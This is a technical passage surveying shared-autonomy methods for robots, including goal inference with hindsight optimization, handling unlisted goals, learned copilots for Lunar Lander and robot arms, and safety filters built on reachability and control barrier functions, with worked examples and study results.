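Suppose the user wants either goal A, ahead and to the left, or goal B, ahead and to the right. Moving forward has a cost-to-go of 4 for both goals. Moving left costs 3 if the goal is A and 8 if it is B, and moving right costs 8 for A and 3 for B. The expected costs depend on p(A):

| p(A) | Forward | Left | Right | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Forward |
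| 0.7 | 4 | 4.5 | 6.5 | Forward |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 7 | Forward or left |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 | Left |

Left has an expected cost of 3p(A) + 8(1 − p(A)) = 8 − 5p(A), which falls below 4 once p(A) exceeds 0.8. By symmetry, right is the best choice when p(A) is below 0.2. A predict-then-act system with a threshold of 0.8 would do nothing until then, even though moving forward was useful from the start. If it instead committed to A when p(A) reached 0.7, it would go left at an expected cost of 4.5.

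The benefit of helping early depends on the possible goals having some useful action in common. If the hand is midway between an object on its left and one on its right, and both are equally likely to be the goal, the pulls toward them cancel. The machine then helps only as one goal becomes more likely, much like a blending system that gives the machine's command more weight as its confidence in the goal rises.

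Hindsight optimization assumes that the uncertainty will disappear, so it underestimates the true cost and never chooses an action in order to learn the goal. For instance, it would not move the hand to a spot where the user's next input would clearly show whether the goal is A or B. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because users constantly provide information anyway, and they argue that a robot that keeps testing people would frustrate them.

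Their implementation used a simple cost function that did not include obstacles. The cost per step was constant far from a target and shrank linearly near it, so the help weakened as the hand arrived and the user could adjust the final position. For an object that the hand could grasp in several ways, the software used the cost-to-go (the total cost of the remaining steps) of the grasp with the lowest cost. To compute it, the software assumed that the user would stop steering and the robot would finish alone. It therefore didn't have to predict future inputs and could update its prediction and action 50 times a second. The arm executed the sum of the user's velocity and the machine's, so the user kept a direct influence on the motion, unlike in the version that Fontaine and Nikolaidis simulated.

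### Grasping and feeding

In the first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person grasped each object once with hindsight optimization and once with Dragan and Srinivasa's blending. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

However, the participants did not like hindsight optimization more than blending. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), although with ten people the difference from the neutral 4 was not significant. They felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant found hindsight optimization faster after some practice but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." Some of those who preferred it had changed their strategy, letting the robot do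 most of the task and making small corrections. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, which suggests that its cost function did not match how they wanted to move.

The feeding experiment involved 23 people without disabilities, but the results exclude one who did not understand the instructions. Each participant made five attempts to spear one of three pieces of food with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the piece.

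Hindsight optimization took 18.5 seconds on average, less time than the predict-then-act system needed just to predict the goal confidently. It was significantly faster than blending and direct control, and blending was no faster than direct control. Hindsight optimization also led to more successful attempts than either, though its advantage over blending was barely significant (p = 0.0498). It required less joystick movement and fewer mode switches, and 8 of the 22 participants never switched modes with it.

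This time participants liked hindsight optimization more than blending (p = 0.012) and ranked it higher (p = 0.006), despite feeling less in control. The reversal fits the earlier finding that people accept more help on harder tasks, but Javdani and colleagues caution that the order of movements also differed between the two tasks. When grasping, users could steer toward the object first and let the robot turn the hand at the end, whereas feeding began with the rotation, so blending helped only after users had done that part themselves.

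Hindsight optimization was slower than full autonomy, and participants did not rank it significantly higher than direct control. The camera's estimate of a piece of food's position was sometimes slightly off, and the software then kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it. Some users still corrected the error, and hindsight optimization had a slightly but not significantly higher success rate than full autonomy. Full autonomy was not popular despite its speed, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted."

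### Wrapping gifts with a robot

The same calculation can help a robot work beside a person instead of sharing control of one arm. In a third experiment, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them. The robot predicted which box the person would work on next and chose a different one. Javdani and colleagues recruited 28 people and analysed data from 26, comparing hindsight optimization with a fixed random order and with a predict-then-act system, which committed to a box once its confidence reached 50 percent.

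| Method | Robot's time (s) | Total time (s) | Trials with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed order | 46.4 | 58.6 | 12 of 26 |
| Predict-then-act | 56.7 | 60.6 | 8 of 26 |
| Hindsight optimization | 64.6 | 65.9 | 0 of 26 |

Hindsight optimization was significantly slower overall than both alternatives. It kept adjusting the robot's motion to the person, while the other methods could plan an efficient movement and carry it out. But it was the only method without collisions, and people spent less time waiting for the robot than with the fixed order (0.46 against 1.62 seconds). Participants' ratings depended significantly on whether a collision had occurred, but not on the method. Since the person usually finished first, a faster robot would have shortened the task, and Javdani and colleagues suggest a cost function that makes the robot move more aggressively.

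Later work replaces hand-written assistance with learned assistance. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) use the same noisily rational model but train a neural network to set the blending weight α from the probabilities of all the goals. They also use the task results to adjust the goal predictor, so it learns the distinctions that matter for helping. When the goal was highly uncertain, their method completed tasks 23 percent faster than methods that infer the goal and set the help in separate steps. According to their analysis, using all the probabilities has no advantage if the best α is the same for every goal.

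They also prove that the best α falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. The proof relies on help becoming more valuable as the belief concentrates on one goal. This doesn't hold for an action such as turning the fork, which is equally useful whichever piece the user wants. The result is therefore consistent with the feeding experiment, where early help was very useful.

### Goals missing from the list

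All these calculations assume that the user's goal is on the list. When it is not, Bayes' rule can give a misleading answer, because the probabilities of the listed goals must still add up to 1. Suppose the user's path has a probability of one in a thousand if they want the cup, and one in a hundred thousand if they want the glass. Both goals explain the path poorly, but the cup explains it a hundred times better than the glass, so its posterior is 0.99. The user may be reaching for a spoon that is not on the list.

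*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a path that led directly to an unlisted goal. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, and a blending rule based on that probability would have given the machine full control. Hindsight optimization has the same weakness, because its sum includes only listed goals.

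Their method, Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), measures how well each goal explains the user's behaviour in absolute terms. It does this by estimating β from the user's path instead of fixing it at 1. In its basic form, the estimate for each goal is

β = tk / (2 × detour),

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in which the user steers. CASA adds a constant to the detour, which keeps β finite when the user steers perfectly. Dividing the detour by time allows for the small errors that everyone accumulates. The machine then assists with the most likely goal, using the weight α = 1 − 1/β, or 0 if β is below 1.

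For example, after 10 steps in three dimensions, tk is 30. A detour cost of 3 gives β = 5 and α = 0.8, so the machine does most of the steering. A detour cost of 30 gives β = 0.5 and α = 0, so the user has full control. If β is low for every goal, the software treats the user's goal as missing from the list. It then prompts for demonstrations, learns a cost function from them and adds the new goal.

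Eleven people tested CASA by using a keyboard to control a simulated robot arm, since the pandemic ruled out a physical arm. CASA did as well as blending when the goal was on the list. For unlisted goals, blending pulled users toward a listed goal near their path, and CASA led to significantly less effort and error. But before it had learned the new goal, CASA was no better than no assistance, and participants rated the two about equally poorly. After five demonstrations, it reduced the effort of reaching a new location, though not the error. It helped more with pouring from a cup, a harder task. A very imprecise user pursuing a listed goal can look like someone doing something new, so CASA may withdraw help from a person who needs it.

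In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) update the list of possible goals during the task. A language model proposes likely next goals from a description of the scene and of what the user has already done. After the user opens an oven, it might add "put food in the oven". The software weighs these goals with the usual Bayesian update and gives the user full control if none of them matches the user's inputs. Fu and colleagues treat the fixed list as a special case in which the software generates goals only once. In their study with 12 people, the method reduced the time participants spent steering and increased their satisfaction, but participants still had to correct the motions it generated.

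Large models also make confidence harder to interpret. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) notes that when vision-language models infer goals, their top choice often switches back and forth. A model can be accurate on average even if its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right, which matters for any system that uses this confidence to set α. *GUIDER* (2026) produces probabilities for the feasible grasps in a scene and leaves the decision about how to help to another component.

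### Users who change their goal

Javdani and colleagues also assume that users have a fixed goal and choose their inputs without considering the robot's help. In practice, people react to what they can tell the robot is doing. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that has correctly inferred that the user wants a tissue, but moves in a direction that could also lead to a cup, so the user keeps steering unnecessarily. If the inference were wrong, the user would notice the mistake late. The paper proposes that the robot move in a way that makes its inferred goal obvious. This conflicts to some extent with hindsight optimization, which favours movements that suit several goals and therefore reveal little about any one of them.

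A robot can also use its movements to change the user's mind. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) considers a user who steers toward one bottle when another would be better, perhaps because the first is too heavy for the robot. The paper models each user with a fixed adaptability, which is the probability that the user switches to the robot's goal after recognizing it. The user guesses the robot's goal from its last few actions, and the robot estimates both the user's current goal and their adaptability from the joystick inputs.

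In this model only the robot's actions move the arm, so a robot rewarded only for the result would ignore the user. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore add a penalty for disagreement. The robot receives a reward of 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and loses up to 0.32 for each step in which it appears to pursue a different goal from the user's. Ignoring discounting, it loses 0.96 over three steps of open disagreement and 1.28 over four, so after more than three steps it loses more than the 1 point it would gain from the better bottle. The robot keeps pursuing that bottle against the user's wishes only while the user seems likely to switch to it.

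An experiment tested the model with 51 people, who each chose which of two bottles to clear from a table first. The experimenters then set the robot to treat the other bottle as better. Of the 16 people whose robot used the model to adapt to them, 9 went for the robot's choice in the last of three trials, and 12 did so at least once. Another 17 people had a robot that only helped with their own goal, and 15 kept their original choice throughout. For the other 18, the robot always went for the bottle it treated as better.

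People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the one that ignored them, and rated it 3.94 out of 5 on average. They did not trust it significantly more or less than the robot that always followed the user, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The experimenters also warned people in these two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They did not warn the group whose robot ignored them, which may have lowered that group's trust.

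The study measured performance by the reward the experimenters assigned to each bottle, and participants had no stake in which one the robot picked up. People may be less willing to defer to the robot over something they care about, such as which piece of food to eat. The method also requires the robot to have better information than the user about which goal is best. If that information is wrong, the robot leads adaptable users away from a correct choice.

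## Copilots learned from data

Software that infers a person's goal needs a list of possible goals, a model of how the system moves and a model of how people steer. All three can be hard to supply. Someone landing a drone could choose almost any spot on the ground, and modeling how the drone responds to its motors may be harder than learning to land it. A copilot can instead be trained to choose an action from the system's state and the person's command. It doesn't have to identify the goal explicitly, because the person's commands already contain information about it.

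### Executing the nearest good action

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a copilot from data. They combined the state and the person's action into one observation, s̃ = (s, aₕ), and trained a neural network to estimate the action value Q(s̃, a), where higher is better. The reward has two parts. The designer writes the first, which penalizes things that are bad whatever the goal, such as speed and tilt. The second depends on whether the attempt succeeded or failed, which the user can report by pressing a button. From many attempts, the network learns which actions tend to end well after a given command in a given state.

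Always executing the action with the highest value would cause a problem, because people steer by watching the effects of their own inputs. The system therefore executes the action most similar to aₕ among those that satisfy

Q(s̃, a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − τ)(Q_max − Q_min).

Q_max and Q_min are the highest and lowest values of any action at that moment. The constant τ, which the paper writes as α, is the tolerance for poor commands. At τ = 0 only the best action qualifies, while at τ = 1 every action does, so the user's command always goes through.

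The main test was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The player can fire the left thruster, the right thruster or neither, with the main engine on or off, which gives six possible actions. Suppose the craft is falling fast and the user fires the left thruster with the main engine off. This action has a value of 2, where values are measured from the worst action. The left thruster with the main engine on has a value of 7, the main engine alone has the highest value, 10, and the other three actions are below 4. With τ = 0.6 the threshold is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the user's own command does not qualify. Similarity is the number of controls that match the user's command, so the copilot chooses the left thruster with the main engine on, which has one match, over the main engine alone, which has none. The craft still moves in the direction the user chose,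 and the copilot slows its fall.

Reddy and colleagues first used simulated pilots. Their "laggy" pilot was an expert program that repeated its previous action 85 percent of the time, to imitate slow reactions. Alone, it landed successfully in 15 percent of attempts and crashed in 75 percent. With the copilot, it succeeded in 29 percent and crashed in 19 percent. The copilot was not given the flags' position, and without a pilot it succeeded in 3 percent.

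Reddy and colleagues strengthened the lander's legs because the original game was too hard for people. Twelve people then played 30 rounds with the copilot and 30 without it. The copilot had trained without a pilot before adapting to each person's data. Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. The teams also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often too. Participants found the copilot helpful for avoiding crashes, though somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in stabilizing the craft.

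In a smaller study, four people flew a real four-rotor drone. They had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects. The copilot had the pad's position but no information about which object to film. All four people succeeded more often with the copilot than alone, but Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal. They set τ to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so the copilot never modified a command. In effect, control switched between the person and the copilot. People turned the camera toward the object, then largely left the copilot to fly to the pad. The study therefore provides little evidence about the rule for choosing the nearest good action.

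### Adding a small correction

Reddy and colleagues' rule works with a short list of discrete actions. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, handle continuous controls by letting the copilot add a correction, called a residual, to the person's command:

a = aₕ + aᵣ.

Weighted blending also adds a correction to the person's action, aᵣ = α(aₘ − aₕ). A residual copilot learns the correction directly, so it does not need a complete plan of its own.

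Training makes the corrections as small as possible while keeping the expected discounted reward J above a threshold d:

minimize E‖aᵣ‖ subject to J ≥ d.

The reward covers only what matters whatever the person's goal is. In Lunar Lander, it penalizes crashing, leaving the area and using fuel, and it encourages slow, upright flight. The copilot must also minimize its corrections, because otherwise it could avoid every crash by cancelling the person's commands and hovering. The training algorithm adds the penalty λ(d − J) to the size of the corrections and gives safety more weight by raising λ until J reaches the threshold d.

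Sixteen people tested the copilot in Lunar Lander and in a variant where they had to fly to a random point in the air. They also flew with a placebo copilot that changed nothing, without being told which was which. Every participant succeeded significantly more often with the real copilot in both games, although it had trained only on the first. The average success rate in Lunar Lander was 90 percent, compared with 30 to 80 percent for the participants in Reddy and colleagues' study. Schaff and Walter warn against a strict comparison because the controls and the lander's legs differed.

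The results were weaker in a simulator where another 16 people flew a quadrotor to a floating target. Eleven of them crashed significantly less often with the copilot, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. The copilot was not rewarded for reaching the target, and a common complaint was that it overrode the pilot's commands in order to steady the quadrotor, so time ran out.

### Simulated pilots and real ones

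Schaff and Walter trained each copilot for 100 million time steps. At Lunar Lander's normal speed of 50 steps per second, that is about 23 days of continuous play, far more than any volunteer would do. Training therefore needs a simulated pilot, and the copilot learns to correct that pilot's mistakes.

Reddy and colleagues made simulated pilots by corrupting an expert program with delays or random actions. Schaff and Walter recorded nine beginners playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate each one, a technique called behavioural cloning. During training, the simulated pilot switched at random among these imitators. The imitators flew terribly, but they made the kinds of mistakes beginners make.

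To see how much the choice of pilot matters, Schaff and Walter tested each copilot with every type of simulated pilot. These are the percentages of Lunar Lander attempts that ended in a crash:

| Copilot | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Imitation pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57 | 79 | 99.6 |
| Trained with laggy pilot | 40 | 50 | 99 |
| Trained with noisy pilot | 7 | 4 | 48 |
| Trained with imitation pilots | 29 | 16 | 1.5 |

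The copilot trained with the laggy pilot barely helped the imitation pilots. Only the copilot trained with the imitation pilots kept them from crashing, but they still landed in the right place in just 0.3 percent of attempts, no more often than without help. People used this same copilot successfully, so a poor result with simulated pilots does not rule out a good one with people.

Training and testing a copilot with the same pilot does not guarantee useful help either. In the drone simulator, the copilot that trained with the laggy pilot mostly held the drone steady. It cut the pilot's crash rate from 23 percent to under 1 percent, but the pilot's success rate also fell, from 68 percent to 6 percent.

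In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) used residual copilots on a physical robot arm for meshing gears, threading a nut onto a bolt and inserting a peg, all with clearances of less than a millimetre. A good simulated pilot is even harder to make for these tasks. Cloning a pilot from recordings requires a lot of data, and the clone can behave erratically once the copilot's corrections lead to situations absent from the recordings.

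Their alternative is a nearest-neighbour pilot, which replays recorded human behaviour. It needs less than five minutes of recordings from the real robot for each task, and these can include failed attempts. At each decision, it finds the recorded moments most similar to the current one in hand position, hand rotation and gripper opening. It picks one at random, favouring the closest, and replays a short run of the commands that followed. Small random disturbances add variety. The same recordings help tune the simulator's friction and motor settings to match the real arm. The copilot then trains entirely in simulation and is used on the real robot without further training.

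Twelve novices tested the copilot on gear meshing and peg insertion, and four experienced operators tested it on nut threading. Participants succeeded more often with the copilot than with direct teleoperation. They also usually finished sooner and reported less workload. In nut threading, where operators often lost alignment or turned the nut too little, success improved by up to 30 percent. On gear meshing, the novices also did better with this copilot than with a residual copilot trained with a cloned pilot.

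In simulation, the copilot that trained with the cloned pilot made almost no progress on nut threading with any pilot, even though the laggy pilot completed about half the task without help. The copilot that trained with the nearest-neighbour pilot raised that pilot's progress from 16 to 81 percent. It raised the cloned pilot's progress only from 3 to 21 percent, so its performance also depended on the pilot. On peg insertion, it slightly hindered an expert pilot, whose progress fell from 99 to 93 percent.

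The copilot also improved the recordings operators produced. Sha and colleagues trained an autonomous gear-meshing policy on successful recordings made with the copilot, and the policy inserted the gear in 9 of 20 attempts. A policy trained on the same number of successful recordings from direct teleoperation never inserted it. A weakness of the method is that the simulated pilot copies how people behave without help, and people may steer differently once they have a copilot.

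### Adding noise and removing it

*To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a copilot only on recordings of good behaviour, without simulated pilots or a reward. The copilot uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Such a network learns to remove noise from examples. It can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time to produce new examples that resemble its training data.

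The examples here pair each of an expert's actions with the state in which the expert took it. Yoneda and colleagues delete the expert's goal from the recordings, so the network learns the whole range of actions that experts take in a given state, whatever their goal. During training, random noise corrupts each action, and the network learns to predict that noise from the corrupted action, the state and the noise level.

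When a person steers, the copilot first adds noise to their command:

ã = √m aₕ + √(1 − m) ε.

Here ε is random noise from a bell curve, and m falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises through 50 steps. The copilot stops adding noise after a fraction ρ of those steps (γ in the paper), then removes it over the same number of steps and executes the result. With ρ = 0.4, it takes 20 steps in each direction. The noise blurs the details of the command but preserves its rough direction, and the denoising network fills in details typical of an expert.

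The pillar example from the discussion of blending shows the effect. Suppose that experts always steered past the pillar at 20 cm per second, half of them to the left and half to the right. The user steers left at only 10 cm per second, which would move the wheelchair 40 cm sideways when it needs 60 cm to clear the pillar. If m = 0.64 and one unit of noise is 20 cm per second, the noisy command is 8 + 12ε cm per second to the left. If ε is 0.2, the noisy command is 10.4 to the left, and the network will most likely turn it into the expert's 20 to the left. If ε is −1.2, the noisy command is 6.4 to the right, and the chair will probably go right. Over all possible values of ε, a perfect denoiser would choose left about 70 percent of the time and right the rest of the time, but never the middle, which a weighted average can choose.

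Adding more noise (a higher ρ) makes the action more typical of an expert but less faithful to the user. At ρ = 0 the command goes through unchanged, and the chair hits the pillar. At ρ = 1 nothing remains of the command, so the chair is equally likely to go left or right. Yoneda and colleagues cite an upper bound on how far the executed action can differ from the user's, which rises with the amount of noise. In their simulations, success usually rose with ρ up to some point, then fell as the copilot began to ignore the user's goal.

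They tested the copilot with simulated pilots like those of Reddy and colleagues. In Lunar Lander with ρ = 0.4, the copilot raised the laggy pilot's success rate from 21 to 75 percent and cut its crash rate from 77 to 10 percent. In a task where a robot arm pushed a block to one of two places, with ρ = 0.2, the laggy pilot's success rate rose from 42 to 74 percent, while an expert's fell from 99 to 95 percent.

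Real pilots were harder to help than simulated ones. Seventeen people played Lunar Lander, with ten test rounds alone and ten with the copilot. The copilot raised their success rate from 2 to 32 percent, but they still crashed in 61 percent of rounds. In simulation, a pilot that did nothing landed correctly in 27 percent of attempts with the copilot, so the people's steering may have contributed little to their landings. Steering seems to have mattered more in the variant with a target in the air, where people's success rate rose from 17 to 35 percent and the idle pilot's reached 20 percent. These comparisons are loose because the people and the simulated pilots were in separate experiments, but they suggest that an expert program with added errors is easier to correct than a beginner.

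Fourteen people also used the copilot with a physical robot arm to place a disk on one of two posts while watching through a camera. With the copilot, every attempt succeeded, compared with 89 percent under direct teleoperation, and the average attempt took 144 steps instead of 209. Participants preferred the assisted version. The task was much easier than Lunar Lander, so there was less room for improvement.

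The method can only help with behaviour that appears in the recordings. For Lunar Lander, Yoneda and colleagues used an expert program to generate 10 million steps of recorded behaviour. Sha and colleagues object that anyone who has a competent autonomous policy may no longer need teleoperation. They also tested a similar diffusion copilot on simulated nut threading. Its expert model completed 61 percent of the task alone but at most 34 percent with any pilot. A pilot's commands can therefore steer a capable model away from actions that would have worked.

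### Faster, more selective help

Removing noise in many small steps takes time, which matters when a copilot has to respond many times a second. Flashback (2025), by Sun and colleagues, uses a consistency model, a network that learns to turn a noisy input into a clean output in one or a few steps. According to *SAPS*, this makes generative copilots practical in real time.

A diffusion copilot also processes every command, including good ones, which is probably why it slightly hindered the expert at block pushing. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (Interventional Diffusion Assistance) keeps Yoneda and colleagues' type of copilot but adds a test for when it should step in. The copilot's proposed action replaces the pilot's only if it has a higher value, so this is arbitration by switching. The test can work with many types of copilot.

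The copilot does not know the user's goal, so such a test is most reliable for actions that are bad whatever the goal is. In Lunar Lander, a command that would tip the craft over is a mistake wherever the user wants to land, but flying left is a mistake only if the landing site is on the right, and only the user knows where the site is.

DiSCo (2026) plans sequences of actions instead of choosing each one separately. At the pillar, a copilot that draws fresh noise at every step might steer left, then right, then left again before the chair is far enough to one side. A copilot that plans a sequence can keep to one side, but it may respond more slowly if the user changes their mind partway through, unless it replans often.

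### Steering a pretrained robot model

Each copilot so far needs training for its own task or family of tasks. Vision-language-action models are already trained on many tasks, but they are unreliable in unfamiliar settings. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which π₀.₅, a leading open model, succeeded in 47 percent of attempts in real environments. Both *SAPS* and *Assistron* use versions of π₀.₅ and leave the model unchanged while a person corrects it.

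*SAPS* combines the person's command with the model's finished action and compares three rules for α. All of them set α to 1 when the person is not steering. Under "takeover", α drops to 0 as soon as the person steers, and under "equal blending" it drops to 0.5. The third rule depends on the angle θ between the two commands:

α = 1/(1 + exp(−6 cos θ)).

If the person's and the model's commands point the same way, α is 0.998 and the model has nearly full control. If the commands are at right angles, α is 0.5. If they are opposed, α is 0.002 and the person has nearly full control. The person therefore gains control as their direction diverges from the model's, but someone who agrees with the direction and wants to go slower has little control over the speed, because the model sets it.

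Fourteen people without disabilities tried these rules on two simulated tasks, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They watched the real arm through a webcam. These were the success rates, in percent:

| Control method | Simulation | Real arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 8 | 8 |
| Person alone | 44 | 35 |
| Takeover | 66 | 77 |
| Equal blending | 44 | 64 |
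| Angle-based blending | 75 | 67 |

On the real arm, all three rules were significantly better than either the person or the model alone. In simulation, only angle-based blending was significantly better than the person alone. Equal blending had no advantage there, probably because one task required long movements directly opposite to the model's, so the two commands cancelled. Participants steered less than half the time under every rule.

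The model's weaknesses mattered less with experienced users. In one simulated task, the experimenters moved an object at least 15 cm from its usual place. The model alone succeeded in 23 percent of attempts, while an expert using equal or angle-based blending succeeded in over 93 percent. A man with quadriplegia who had extensive experience with robots tried all three rules at home. On the real arm, he finished tasks about 16 percent faster than with manual control and succeeded just as often, but he preferred manual control.

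In *Assistron*, the user speaks an instruction and the model moves the arm toward the object. Song and colleagues argue that such models often interpret the task correctly but fail at the moment of contact, when they grasp, insert or release something. The software therefore prompts the user to help when the model is about to open or close the gripper and an image classifier on the wrist camera detects that contact is close. The user then guides the hand with a joystick and operates the gripper. The user can also step in at any other time.

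During these interventions, *Assistron* does not average the two commands. It treats the joystick command u as imprecise evidence about the right action and applies Bayes' rule:

p(a | u) ∝ p(u | a) p(a).

The model supplies p(a), the probability of each action in the current scene. If going left and going right are both plausible, a push to the left from the person makes the leftward actions more probable. This is similar to Trautman's method of scoring pairs of paths.

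The calculation takes place while the model generates the action. π₀.₅ uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that turns random noise into an action in small steps, from time t = 0 to t = 1. At each step the model has an estimate â of the finished action. *Assistron* adds a push of w(u − â) toward the user's command, with the strength

w = [(1 − t)/t] / [(1 − t)²/((1 − t)² + t²) + σ²].

The designer chooses σ², the assumed uncertainty of the joystick command. A lower σ² gives the person more authority. Halfway through, at t = 0.5, w is 1.67 if σ² is 0.1 and 0.4 if σ² is 2. As t approaches 1, the push fades and the model completes the action.

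Yoneda and colleagues' method was a poor fit for this model. At each step π₀.₅ generates 32 numbers, but only 8 of them control the robot, and a joystick command doesn't specify the other 24. Filling these with random noise made the arm move erratically. On a drawer task, *Assistron*'s method reduced jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to less than a sixth. In a separate comparison on the same task, it produced significantly shorter movements than weighted blending or direct teleoperation.

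Seventeen novices used *Assistron* to rearrange a table in five steps, including opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. They also did the task with only a joystick and with only spoken instructions to the model.

| Control method | Steps completed (%) | Time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken instructions only | 13.7 | ran out of time (420) |
| Joystick only | 96.3 | 305.9 |
| *Assistron* | 91.3 | 324.5 |

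*Assistron* was far more successful than the model alone. It was neither faster nor more successful than the joystick, but it took less effort to use. Participants steered or spoke for 56.5 percent of the time (about 183 seconds), 40 percent less than with the joystick alone. They reported significantly less mental and physical effort, but they also reported less trust and felt less strongly that the robot did what they wanted.

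Song and colleagues also found that people who were slow with the joystick saved the most time with *Assistron* (a correlation of 0.76). Part of this correlation would appear even if the times varied at random, because the time saved is the joystick time minus the *Assistron* time, so an unusually slow joystick run raises both the joystick time and the time saved.

The joystick results help explain why *SAPS* raised success rates and *Assistron* did not. Without assistance, participants in the *SAPS* study completed only 35 percent of the real tasks. They had 50 seconds per attempt and failed if they knocked an object over. Participants in the *Assistron* study had seven minutes and completed nearly everything by hand, so the model could reduce their work but had little room to raise the success rate. *Assistron* also cannot reliably recover when its model misinterprets the instruction. If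 the model assigns a very low probability to the movement needed to correct the error, the Bayesian calculation counteracts the user's input. Song and colleagues suggest returning to plain manual control in such cases.

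## Filters that keep commands inside a safe set

A safety filter changes only unsafe commands, so it does not have to guess the person's goal. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) points out that some users have no goal to guess, such as a rehabilitation patient in a leg exoskeleton who just wants to wander around.

Whether a command is safe depends on what can happen afterwards. A car that is 10 m from a wall at 20 m/s has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Such a situation is an inevitable collision state, and a filter has to keep the system out of these states too. The safe set S therefore contains only states from which some sequence of actions avoids a collision indefinitely. At every step, the filter solves

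minimize ‖a − aₕ‖² subject to s′ ∈ S,

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. Changing the person's command only as much as safety requires is the principle of minimal intervention.

### A braking example

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 8 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/(2 × 8) = v²/16 metres to stop, so a state is safe if the distance d to the obstacle is at least v²/16. At 20 m/s, the car needs 25 m to stop. The filter chooses a new command every 0.1 seconds.

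At 27 m, the driver asks to accelerate at 2 m/s². One step later, the car would be moving at 20.2 m/s with 24.99 m left, but would need 20.2²/16 = 25.50 m to stop. If it held its speed, it would have exactly the 25 m it needs. The filter therefore allows an acceleration of at most 0.

At the next step the car has 25 m left, and only full braking is safe. Braking fully slows it to 19.2 m/s with 23.04 m left, which again is exactly the stopping distance, so the filter has to keep braking fully until the car stops. The driver feels the car go from no braking to full braking within a tenth of a second.

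### Reachability and barrier functions

The braking example has a simple formula for the safe set, but most systems do not. One general method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, use to build a filter for racing drivers. It starts from a margin g(s), such as the current distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative once the system has failed. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the system acts as safely as possible from now on. It satisfies

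V(s) = min{ g(s), max V(s′) },

where the maximum is over all available actions. A computer can divide the possible states into a grid, start with V = g, and apply the equation repeatedly. Each pass extends the calculation one step further into the future. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set.

For the car, the safest action is full braking, and the smallest margin is the distance left when it stops, so V = d − v²/16. At a distance of 10 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the current margin g is 10, but V is 10 − 25 = −15, so a collision is inevitable. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the best grid methods can typically handle at most six.

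A control barrier function is a function h(s) with two properties. First, h is negative in every failure state. Second, in every state with h(s) ≥ 0, at least one action satisfies

h(s′) ≥ κ h(s),

where κ is a constant that is at least 0 and less than 1. The filter chooses the closest command to the person's that satisfies this inequality. Since h can lose only a limited share of its value at each step, it never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

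Designers often derive h by hand from a model of the system, or train a neural network to represent it. A hand-derived function may define a smaller safe set than necessary. For example, a designer who assumes the car can brake at only 4 m/s² gets h = d − v²/8. This is a valid barrier function, but at 20 m/s it requires 50 m of distance instead of 25 m. Oh et al. prove that the safety value V is itself a barrier function, so a filter can use the largest safe set and still correct the driver gradually.

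A barrier function can limit quantities other than distance. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) uses one to limit the operator's workload by regulating the assistance. It sets the limit using a model of how the operator would perform without help. The filter always has an allowed option because it can switch the assistance off.

### Correcting early or at the last moment

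The constant κ determines how early the filter intervenes. With κ = 0, it acts only when the next state would otherwise be unsafe, as in the braking example. Suppose the car is 33 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the driver tries to hold that speed. With h = d − v²/16, the filter applies the following braking:

| Time (s) | Braking with κ = 0 (m/s²) | Braking with κ = 0.7 (m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
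| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 5.4 |

Both settings avoid the collision. The higher value makes the correction smoother but takes some control from the driver earlier. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in aircraft intervenes late so that the pilot stays in control for longer.

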